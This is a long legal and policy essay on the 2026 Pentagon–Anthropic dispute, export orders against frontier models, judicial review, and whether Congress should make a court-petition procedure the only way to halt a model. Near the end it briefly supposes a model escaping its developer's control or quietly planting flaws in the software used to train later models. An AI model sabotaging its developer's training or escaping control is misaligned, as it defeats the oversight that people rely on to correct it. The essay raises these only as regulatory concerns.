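The Pentagon has a real interest here. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, a weaker reason to declare the vendor a security risk, and a very poor reason to tell other contractors, such as a boot supplier, what software to use.

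On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The boycott of Anthropic's other business has no legal force.

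### When does a customer become a regulator?

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since added many rules about competition and fairness, but the government keeps that basic freedom. Legal problems arise when officials use contracts to control what a supplier does outside the contract. The leading cases concern labour unions, because federal labour law leaves some matters for employers and workers to settle without government interference.

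In the Boston Harbor case of 1993, a Massachusetts agency had to clean up the harbour, a job it expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. Because strikes would have been very expensive, its project manager negotiated an agreement in which the unions promised not to strike, and the agency required every contractor on the job to accept the agreement. Non-union builders argued that the state was regulating labour relations, which federal law forbade. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the agency was buying construction work and wanted it done on time, as a private owner would, and that its condition applied only to that project.

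Two years later President Clinton ordered federal agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. A bill to ban the practice had recently failed in the Senate. Clinton relied on a 1949 statute that lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and the government argued that he was acting as a customer, as in *Boston Harbor*. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the appeals court in Washington struck the order down. It reasoned that the order set broad policy for thousands of companies and millions of workers, and that Clinton could not use contracts to take away employers' right under federal labour law to hire permanent replacements.

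In 2002, the same court approved a different purchasing order, in which President George W. Bush told agencies neither to require nor to forbid agreements like the Boston one on federally funded construction. The court considered this a decision about how to run the government's own projects, partly because contractors could still sign whatever agreements they liked on other jobs.

These cases suggest asking whether a purchasing condition reaches work the government is not paying for. If the Pentagon refuses to buy a model whose developer limits its military uses, that looks like *Boston Harbor*, because the condition concerns the Pentagon's own use. Hegseth's ban on contractors looks like a more extreme version of *Reich*, because he tried to control private companies' dealings with each other that had no connection with military work. Lin drew a similar line in her First Amendment ruling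 for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treating the measures as an exercise of sovereign power because they went far beyond ending a contract.

A harder case would be an order that agencies buy only from developers that let the government test every model before public release. As a buyer, the government would benefit from learning more about its supplier. But it would also be controlling when the developer could sell to the public.

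*Reich* would not necessarily help the developer against such an order. Clinton lost because a federal statute protected the practice his order tried to stop. An exclusive-authority clause would protect a developer from one kind of command, but it would not give the developer a right to release a model on any terms and still win federal contracts. The developer would have to persuade a court that the purchasing rule amounted to a suspension. The government would reply that the developer could still release the model whenever it liked and would lose only the government as a customer.

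The government also has a precedent from the 1970s, when President Carter tried to slow inflation with voluntary limits on wages and prices. The statute behind the programme did not authorise mandatory economic controls, but Carter told agencies to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that ignored the limits. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the same appeals court upheld the policy, reasoning that nobody has a right to a government contract and that companies could decline to bid. A President could try to make compliance with a voluntary AI standard a condition of federal contracts in the same way.

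### The accord and the auditors

Such a standard already exists. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained promises but no dates until 3 December. That day the companies met the White House's AI task force, or SI Force, whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They agreed that by 31 December each company would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates in January cover control standards and reviews by company boards.

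The accord is "nonbinding," according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it. The task force is also new, having formally adopted its charter only in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

A licence is a permission that a company needs before it can lawfully act. On paper, the accord is not a licence, because none of its reported terms makes a release depend on the approval of an auditor or an official. Having to hire an auditor who cannot stop a release is a fairly mild burden. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluation by law, which suggests that at least one of the six needed little pressure.

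An arrangement can still work as a licence if officials punish companies that stay out of it. The administration can do this by sending an export letter like the one in June or by withholding contracts. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export controls, hinted at sending such a letter. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials had asked staff at Commerce's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office. If one office receives the test results and also influences export letters and contracts, a developer will find it hard to treat its requests as optional.

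That is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a threat. The companies may have signed because they wanted outside audits or hoped to head off a stricter law. The first good evidence will come if one of the six misses the December date or a developer outside the accord releases a powerful model without an auditor. The accord is voluntary if nothing happens to that company, but it has become a licence in practice if Commerce restricts the model's exports a week later and mentions the missing audit. Even then, the company could use an exclusive-authority clause only against the export restriction, and only if the clause covered it. The accord itself would still be, at least in form, a voluntary promise by the company.

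The voluntary June arrangement for early government access to models comes closer to a licence, because it can affect when and how a developer releases a model. A clause about orders would not cover a request that a company chose to accept.

### Persuasion and threats

Officials may try to persuade a company to do almost anything, but the Constitution limits threats, mainly when officials use them to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurance companies in New York. It alleged that after a 2018 school shooting she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's, raised legal violations in their business, and then offered leniency if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to such groups.

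The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Vullo was free to criticise the association and to enforce insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish its views. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

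*Vullo* is useful to a developer because officials can hurt a company through its business partners. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site. Both did so within days, and an appeals court ordered him to stop. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, cites this case among others on informal coercion. A frontier developer depends just as heavily on a few suppliers of chips and computing power. If an official warned a cloud company to drop a developer because its chief executive had criticised the President, the developer would have a strong claim.

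Officials who press a developer over a dangerous model would usually want to stop a product, regardless of the company's opinions. An official might tell a developer to delay a release or expect an export letter, because tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, but it would be asking a court to extend *Vullo* well beyond its facts.

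Officials often have both a business reason and a political reason for the same action, and the Anthropic rulings show how much the outcome depends on which one a court believes. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over contract terms could not involve speech, and she found that the company's public criticism had driven the Pentagon's measures. The appeals court found that the refusal of a contract term had driven the exclusion. Hegseth's public post calling the company arrogant made Lin's finding easier to reach. A developer would have much less evidence if an official made the same threat by telephone and mentioned only safety.

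### What a drafter would have to write

Each of these practices needs its own sentence in the statute, because the word "suspend" covers none of them well. The easiest to stop is the boycott:

> "No officer or agency of the United States may require any person to stop using a frontier model, or dealing with its developer, in work that the person does not perform for the United States."

This would cost the government very little as a buyer. The Pentagon could still keep a model out of weapons, out of its own networks and out of whatever a contractor delivers to it. It would lose only a power over contractors' other business that it has already conceded it does not have under existing law. The sentence would overlap with sanctions on foreign developers, though, so it would need an exception for those. A second sentence could deal with contracts that officials use as a lever:

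> "No officer or agency may refuse, end or attach a condition to a contract for the purpose of causing a developer to withdraw or delay a frontier model for other customers."

The drawbacks are much greater here. A company that lost a contract could allege a hidden purpose and demand officials' emails to prove it. During the case, the government might have to keep paying for a model it distrusted, or explain classified concerns to a judge. The appeals court that refused in April to halt Claude's exclusion was reluctant to supervise "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Many judges would be similarly reluctant to enforce this sentence.

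The drafter could add that an agency may always choose a model for its own use on grounds of price, performance, security or contract terms. That would protect the Pentagon's original decision to stop buying Claude, which even Lin thought it was entitled to make. It would also let any official cite one of those grounds to hide another motive. A better compromise might be to leave agencies free to pick their suppliers but require written reasons, advance notice and a chance to reply before the government excludes a developer across all agencies. Contractors accused of fraud already get similar protection under the rules on debarment, the process that bars a company from federal contracts. These requirements would slow the government somewhat, and it would need an exception for real emergencies.

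Threats are the hardest to put into words. A drafter might try:

> "No officer of the United States may threaten to use any federal power in order to obtain a restriction on a frontier model that the officer could not order under this Act."

Officials would still need to be able to warn a developer before petitioning a court, since such a warning often settles a dispute without a hearing. They would also need to share evidence of danger quickly and frankly. The June talks with Anthropic helped produce a stronger filter. If every blunt conversation could lead to a lawsuit, government lawyers would tell officials to say less, and a developer might hear about a flaw in its model later than it should.

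Congress could instead require officials to record any request to delay, restrict or withdraw a model and to send the record to the relevant committees within, say, 30 days. Officials could still make such requests, and a determined one could avoid the requirement by hinting in private. But if a developer refused a request and then received an export letter or lost a contract, the record would give it some evidence of a connection.

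## Who could enforce the clause in court, and how quickly?

A developer that received a forbidden order could sue to enforce the clause, as could some of its customers, but a final ruling would probably take months or years. Export orders are especially hard to challenge because Congress has exempted them from ordinary court review. Most firms would obey even an unlawful order while they challenged it in court, since disobeying could be a crime.

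Suppose a strong version of the clause is law, and it bars federal officers from ordering a frontier model's withdrawal, or requiring a licence for access to it, without first petitioning a court. The Commerce Secretary then sends a developer such an order without petitioning.

### The ordinary route, and the export exemption

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a judge to set it aside as contrary to law. If the Federal Trade Commission violated the clause, a developer would only have to persuade a judge that the clause forbade what the commission did.

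Export orders are different because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts "the functions exercised under" the 2018 export statute from the APA's main sections, including those on judicial review. Its two exceptions concern hearings over penalties and would not cover a licence requirement.

Other emergency powers lack so broad an exemption. The U.S. Code exempts regulations under the Defense Production Act from the APA's procedural sections, but the exemption does not list the sections on judicial review. IEEPA has no such exemption, so TikTok could sue Commerce under the APA in 2020. An official who can choose between statutes and wants to avoid court therefore has good reason to choose export law.

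A developer might argue that the exemption does not apply because a forbidden order is not a "function" under the export statute. FedEx made a similar argument in a footnote to its brief in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Judge Patricia Millett replied that FedEx had merely repackaged its main claim and had raised the point too briefly to preserve it. A developer could argue it more fully but would probably still lose, because an exemption that covered only lawful orders would block only suits that were bound to fail anyway.

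### Ultra vires review

Without the APA, the developer would have to ask for ultra vires review, in which a court considers whether an official acted wholly outside their legal powers. Courts allowed such suits long before the APA, but plaintiffs rarely win them.

FedEx had paid $370,000 in one settlement and $500,000 in another over shipments that needed export licences. It then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish it for helping with violations it knew nothing about. The appeals court in Washington ruled against it. Judge Millett wrote that to win such a challenge, a company must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", not just that it made an ordinary mistake of law.

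Eleven days later the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its export blacklist over forced labour, which the mill denied. The mill pointed out that the section creating the list refers to dangers such as weapons and terrorism but not to human rights. That argument might have had a chance in an ordinary suit, but Judge Gregory Katsas held that it could not succeed in ultra vires review, which requires a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. He also relied on another section, which lets the Secretary take any other necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law".

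Those last words would help a frontier developer, because an exclusive-authority clause is a prohibition and Commerce could not use that residual power to do what the clause forbids. The developer could also cite an express ban, which neither FedEx nor the mill had.

The ban would have to be clear, though. If the clause only barred officials from "suspending" a model, the government could win in ultra vires review just by showing that its reading of that word was arguable. A vague clause is therefore much weaker against an export order than against most other orders.

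In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local landowner, Fasken, challenged a licence to store nuclear waste. The law let only a "party" to the licensing proceeding seek review, and neither was one. They argued that they could sue anyway because the commission had no power to grant the licence. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. It limited this kind of challenge, called ultra vires review, to cases in which an agency acts entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. It added that such review is unavailable to people who had another adequate way into court. Texas and Fasken had one, because they could have appealed a refusal to admit them as parties.

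*Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might limit ultra vires suits more widely. The ruling should do little harm to a developer with a clearly worded clause and no other route to court, but it creates a problem for a drafter who gives some people a right to sue and overlooks others.

### When the President makes the decision

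The APA does not help against an order the President signs himself, because he is not an agency under it. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) adds another obstacle. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that officials had violated a 1990 statute when they drew up the list of bases to close, so the President could not lawfully approve it.

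In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review the President's approval of a list of military bases to close, because the statute left approval to his discretion. It also held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. That holding makes it harder for plaintiffs to turn a statutory complaint into a constitutional one, as they often try to do. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on *Dalton* to reject such a claim from aid groups after the President froze foreign-aid money.

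*Dalton* may not bar a suit to enforce an exclusive-authority clause. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which concerned President Clinton's order on replacing strikers, the government argued that *Dalton* barred the suit. The appeals court disagreed, reading *Dalton* to cover decisions that Congress had given to the President without limits. An exclusive-authority clause is a limit. The employers in *Reich* sued the Labor Secretary, who had to carry out the order. A developer would similarly sue the Commerce Secretary, so the judge would not have to command the President directly.

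*Dalton* matters more if the clause has an exception, such as one that applies "when the President finds that national security requires immediate action". A court would probably treat that finding as his to make, so he could avoid the clause by signing one. A drafter could reduce this risk by tying the exception to something a judge can check, such as an attack that has already begun, and by having the exception expire after a few days.

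### Questions of law and questions of fact

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, including how far an agency's powers extend. For the forty years before that, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In an ordinary suit, Commerce could therefore no longer win just by offering a reasonable definition of "suspend".

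*Loper Bright* may do little for a developer that receives an export order. The Supreme Court based the decision on the APA's judicial review section, which the export statute excludes. In the FedEx and Changji cases, the appeals court had treated ultra vires review as even more favourable to the government than the rule *Loper Bright* replaced. The decision has therefore probably widened the gap between export cases and ordinary ones. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects courts to keep upholding Commerce's broad national-security decisions about its blacklist, but advises the department to give companies reasons based on facts.

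Judges also defer to officials on national security. Katsas applied this extra deference even to the meaning of the export statute. Such deference is easier to justify on questions of fact, such as whether a foreign intelligence service is trying to obtain a model, because officials have information and expertise that judges lack. A developer is therefore better off with a clause that a judge can apply without assessing the danger, for example by checking whether the Secretary required a licence without petitioning a court.

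The developer may never see some of the evidence, because judges can read classified material in private, as IEEPA expressly allows. But the government cannot withhold everything. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the appeals court in Washington held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that the Constitution entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

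A developer could make the same claim without meeting the ultra vires test. But the claim in *Ralls* is about procedure, so if the developer won on it, Commerce might have to hand over some documents and listen to a reply, and could then issue the same order again. The developer might also argue that the order restricts speech, an aspect of the June shutdown that the Cato Institute emphasised.

Freedom-of-information law is too slow to help. A law firm representing the Chinese chipmaker YMTC asked Commerce in September 2023 for records about the company's blacklisting. According to WorldECR (2025), a judge ruled more than two years later that Commerce had not adequately justified withholding them.

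### Customers, rivals and the reach of an injunction

A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably fix. The developer can easily do this because it knows it has received an order, whereas most people who challenged the surveillance programme in the 2000s could not prove that anyone had listened to them.

A customer who loses access to a model also has an injury, but the government would argue that the developer caused it by shutting out people the order did not cover. The customer could cite *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's emission rules for cars. The rules bound carmakers, but they predictably reduced fuel sales. An American customer could argue that a developer without nationality records would just as predictably shut down its service.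 Legion LegalTech, the company that sued in June, had a simpler case because the order covered its Canadian programmers.

Rival developers would usually have no injury to sue over, since they tend to gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline. A rival could sue if it had built its own product on the suspended model, or if it had solid evidence, not just a general fear, that Commerce was about to send it the same letter.

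The plaintiff's identity also affects how much a judge can order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone in the country. An injunction may go no further than is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

This hardly hurts a developer that sues for itself, because its relief is not complete until it can serve all its customers again. If Legion alone sued, a judge might only order Commerce to let Legion's programmers use the model. A second developer with an identical letter would need to bring its own case.

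*CASA* left some broader remedies available. People in the same position can sue as a class, and within two weeks of the decision a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. The Court also left open whether a judge may set an agency's action aside for everyone under the APA. That remedy would not be available against an export order, because the exemption removes the APA section that authorizes it.

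### An order on Friday evening

A developer receives an export letter at six o'clock on a Friday evening. The letter requires a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, may use the company's newest model. It takes effect immediately and warns of criminal penalties. The company does not know its customers' nationalities. Its lawyers read the exclusive-authority clause and are 90% sure the letter is unlawful.

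The company has to decide that night whether to keep the model running. A wilful violation of the export statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The company could argue that it honestly believed the letter was void, but its executives would risk prison if the argument failed. Civil penalties do not require fault. The statute sets the maximum at $300,000 per violation, since raised for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If Commerce treated each foreign user as a separate violation, a thousand users could cost the company $300 million.

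The developer may not control whether its model stays online. Its cloud provider could be liable for aiding a violation, and the FedEx ruling lets Commerce impose civil penalties on a provider without proving that it knew about the violation. A provider that has heard about the letter would be under heavy pressure to disconnect the model, and it has much less to gain than the developer from going to court. The developer will almost certainly switch the model off.

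A developer's lawyers can ask for a temporary restraining order on a Saturday, because a federal court has a judge on call for emergencies who can hold a hearing by telephone. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

The judge will consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and whether an order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. A strong clause helps most with the first factor. On harm, the government will argue that the developer is only losing money, and the developer will answer that it is unlikely ever to recover that money from the government. In the procurement dispute, according to Axios, the Pentagon argued that there was no irreparable harm because the officials' online posts had no legal force. The government could not make that argument about a letter that carries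 criminal penalties.

The public interest is the developer's weakest point. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the leading case on injunctions, the Supreme Court lifted whale-protection limits that a judge had placed on the Navy's use of sonar, largely because it accepted admirals' evidence about the need for training. A judge who has one weekend to decide, and perhaps a sealed statement about foreign spies, may prefer to leave the letter in force until both sides have filed full arguments.

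If so, the company spends the first week preparing for a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would stay in force until the case ends. Courts can grant these quickly: Anthropic won its injunction in the procurement dispute on 26 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), 23 days after the formal designation. But even at that pace, a court would not have ruled on the June order before Commerce withdrew it.

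Commerce will probably offer a deal during that week, such as access for a list of approved customers in return for a new filter. The company is losing revenue every day, and its customers are trying other models. Accepting may be sensible even for a company that expects to win in court.

If Commerce withdraws the letter, it will ask the judge to dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide. The developer could oppose dismissal by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on it based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. The same reasoning would apply to a withdrawn export letter, but few companies would want to pay for a long case about an order that no longer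 affects them.

If there is no deal and the developer wins its injunction, the government can immediately ask an appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, to put the order back in force during the appeal. If the developer loses, it faces a long wait. The Chinese mill sued in July 2021, according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. It lost its request for an injunction that November and its appeal in July 2022, and both rulings concerned only temporary relief. After a year, a frontier developer would probably have already replaced the model in dispute.

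Yahoo is one of the few technology companies known to have resisted a national-security order. In 2007 it refused to hand over users' communications under a new surveillance law and contested the order in a secret court, which ruled against it in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 for each day Yahoo continued to refuse. Yahoo began to comply in May, three months before it lost its appeal. Even if its legal argument had been correct, it would have had to choose between complying and risking the fines before the appeal was decided.

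### Provisions that would make the clause easier to enforce

Published accounts of Anthropic's draft bill describe how Commerce would go to court to stop a model, but not how a developer would go to court to stop Commerce. The rule against deference that Hashim describes applies only to Commerce's own petition, so it would not help a developer that had received an export letter instead. An invented provision might fill the gap:

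> "Any person harmed by an order that this section forbids may sue to stop it, and section 4821 of title 50 does not apply. The order loses its effect five days after the suit begins unless a judge has found that it is probably lawful. No penalty applies to conduct while the order is without effect."

The right to sue would replace ultra vires review with an ordinary case, in which the judge chooses the better reading of the clause. The provision's coverage of "any person" matters because, if it covered only the developer, the government could cite the nuclear-waste case to argue that Congress had created a system of review and left customers out of it. Customers would then depend on the developer, which might prefer to settle.

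A right to sue does not guarantee a quick ruling. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered Michael and Chantell Sackett, who were building a house in Idaho, to restore what it said was a protected wetland. They faced fines of up to $75,000 a day. In 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously held that they could challenge the order at once instead of waiting for the agency to sue them. They won in 2023, sixteen years after the order.

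The automatic stay in the second sentence would do more to change the company's position. Every day of delay hurts the developer under present law, whereas the invented provision would require the government to get a judge's approval by the fifth day to keep its order in effect. An immediate stay would favour the developer even more, but it would let a company keep a dangerous model running just by filing a complaint.

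Congress has set deadlines for judges in other laws. A company that receives certain surveillance directives can challenge them in the foreign-intelligence court, where a judge must make an initial review within five days and, unless the challenge is frivolous, rule within 30 days after that. But a deadline alone is weak, because nobody can punish a judge for missing it. Under the invented provision, the order lapses if the judge has not ruled by the deadline.

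*Miller v. French* (2000) gives that approach some support. Congress had required that court orders on prison conditions be suspended automatically if a judge did not rule in time on a request to end them. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, though it left open whether a very short deadline might be unfair to a party. The government might raise that objection to a five-day limit, particularly if the evidence was classified, so a drafter might let the judge extend the deadline once.

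The sentence on penalties applies if an appeals court later revives the order. Without it, Commerce might try to punish the company for serving foreign users while the order was blocked. The law on this is unsettled. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justices John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall disagreed about whether an injunction protects people from later punishment if a higher court reverses it. A cautious company might therefore keep its model offline even after winning an injunction, unless the statute removed the risk.

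With this provision in force, the developer would probably still switch its model off on Friday night. But if it sued on Saturday, the order would lapse the following Thursday unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to keep it in force. Commerce could then send a new letter on Friday citing another statute, and the five days would start again. The provision should therefore bar any later order with substantially the same effect unless a court approves it first.

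## Should Congress make one procedure the only one?

Congress should probably make one procedure exclusive only for orders that take a model away from the American public because of its capabilities, and only if officials can act for a few days before a judge rules. A broader clause would protect developers better against a vindictive administration, but any mistake in the new statute would then leave the government with no other way to act.

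The dispute over Anthropic's draft has mixed up whether a judge must approve an order before it takes effect and whether officials may use some other power instead. Congress could require a judge's approval and still leave every older power in place, or it could let Commerce act alone and at once but make that procedure the only one. Critics and defenders of the draft have mostly argued about the judge. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse" (quoted by Mowshowitz). That is a good reason for a court to check what Commerce does, but barring every other department from using its own powers needs a separate argument.

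### What developers and their customers would gain

Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary orders. Two departments acted against it within four months under different statutes, and one judge found that officials had punished the company for its opinions. Even Hashim, who dislikes the draft, calls it the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, shares the worry and opposes "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* thought an executive power to approve models in advance would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration".

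The Constitution already forbids officials from retaliating against a developer for its speech, but the developer has to prove the official's motive. Under an exclusive-authority clause, the developer would only have to show that the official skipped the required procedure.

Even if the procedure were exclusive, a hostile Secretary could follow it and petition only against companies he disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that the government must treat like cases alike. If hacking ability justified the June order, he writes, other laboratories should have received letters too. The statute would also need an equal-treatment rule like one in Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, which would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The judge would also have to let the developer bring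 evidence about its rivals' models.

Frazier's other complaints are about notice. The public learned of the June order from Anthropic, not from the government, and almost nobody had expected export law to be used this way, so no developer could have planned for it. If a statute set out the procedure, companies would know beforehand what evidence the government needs and when they can answer it.

Congress could, however, require notice and a hearing without making any one procedure exclusive. It could add both requirements to the export statute. Supporters of an exclusive-authority clause would reply that officials would then turn to whichever statute Congress had forgotten to amend. That is a strong objection, but Congress could meet it with a rule that covers every statute and still lets officials use them all. For example, it could provide that no federal order may withdraw a model from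 the public, under any statute, unless the developer gets written reasons within two days and a hearing within ten. Such a rule would give developers most of the fairness they want without removing any official's authority.

A single procedure would give customers some predictability. Axios described the administration's approach as a series of company-specific interventions with few published standards. A hospital that builds its records system on a frontier model would want to know who can shut the model off and on what grounds.

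Allies have the same interest, but the clause might do little for them. Mowshowitz thinks the June order permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. But Cimino says export controls would survive, and it was export controls that cut off the British and the Canadians. An exclusive procedure that left export law alone would therefore reassure an American hospital much more than a Canadian one. Congress could help allies more directly by requiring Commerce to give thirty days' notice before restricting access from a list of allied countries.

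The remaining argument for exclusivity is that it would force the government to become competent. Bailey (2026) wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, for the American Enterprise Institute, that the country had no dependable way to measure the danger from frontier models, no settled procedure for responding to it, and no institution designed for either job. Bullock objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise in June and improvised. A Secretary who can act by sending a letter has little need for a testing laboratory or for lawyers who can explain its results to a judge, but he would need both if he could act only by petition.

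This pressure might not work, and the public would bear the risk if it failed. Bullock himself warns that nobody can build regulatory expertise in days or even months, and notes that Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. If the Secretary is uninterested, an exclusive power is worse than no exclusive power, because nobody else can step in. Other proposals would also need new institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a plan from OpenAI, found that most of what the plan needed to work did not yet exist, including agreed risk thresholds and bodies to assess models.

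If Congress delayed the exclusive rule until the Secretary certified that his department was ready, a Secretary who preferred letters could keep using them by never certifying. A fixed date would press the department to prepare, but the rule might take effect before the department had its laboratory.

### What the government would lose

A later order or hearing can't undo some harms, such as the publication of a model's weights or infection with an engineered virus. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He calls the way this happened in June terrible and ad hoc, and would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

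Invented figures show why this view is attractive. Suppose that each day of a mistaken shutdown costs $100 million, and each day a dangerous model stays online costs $10 billion on average. If officials put the chance of danger at *p*, waiting a day has an expected cost of *p* × $10 billion, while acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100 million. The two are equal when *p* is about 1%, so officials who saw a 2% chance of danger should act before they are sure.

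The same figures would still justify a shutdown on the eighteenth day, or the hundredth, if the estimate stayed at 2%. When the possible harm is that large, almost any suspicion justifies almost any order, and an official with a grudge can always claim a 2% chance. Someone other than that official has to examine the evidence behind the estimate. There may not be time for that on the first evening, but there usually is by the end of the week.

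A defender of the court petition would add that a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing from the company. If Commerce had solid test results, the petition might delay action by a day. The delay becomes serious when Commerce suspects a danger but cannot yet prove it, which would often be the case at present.

The government knows little about what happens inside a frontier laboratory. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Nathan Calvin's Encode, complained that lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. A demanding legal standard in court puts the burden of proof on the side with less information. It also rewards a developer for not testing its models, since Commerce then has no results to use.

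But officials who know little are also more likely to shut down a harmless model. In June they acted on Amazon's findings, and Anthropic's later tests suggested that older models could do the same things. It would make more sense to give the government better information than to let it act without any. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation requiring embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company. He had earlier suggested giving them access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. With evaluators in every laboratory, Commerce could bring a much better case to court, and exclusivity would do the public less harm.

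Anthropic's framework also offers a simpler answer that seems to be missing from its draft bill. The framework suggests letting an agency act when a developer has not published a required report, has used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or has not given the evaluator enough time or access. An agency can prove any of these violations without proving that the model is dangerous. Remedies could include barring the developer from releasing more models until it corrects the violation. By Stanciuc's account, the draft would let an agency block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent danger above the damage threshold.

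Thresholds matter more when a procedure is exclusive, because other officials may be unable to deal with dangers the thresholds leave out. For example, a model might quietly plant flaws in the software its developer uses to train later models. The eventual harm could be enormous, but it would be hard to call imminent on any particular day. The framework listed automated AI research as one of its four main risks, but the draft's reported grounds for blocking cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

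Cimino replies that the threshold does not restrict the government's other tools. But he cannot both rely on those older powers to cover what the threshold leaves out and promise developers that officials will not use them.

Congress could lower the threshold, but no list of dangers will stay accurate for long. Hashim criticises the draft for never letting Commerce set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. A developer would object that a department able to redefine danger could widen its own power. Requiring Commerce to publish a new standard before it petitions under that standard would meet much of this objection, because Commerce could not then invent a rule at short notice to use against a particular company.

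Hashim's most serious charge is that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. One reply is that officials may not have the legal power to stop one today. Bullock calls the authority behind the June order potentially questionable, and Congress gives up little if it replaces a power that courts might reject with one that they would uphold.

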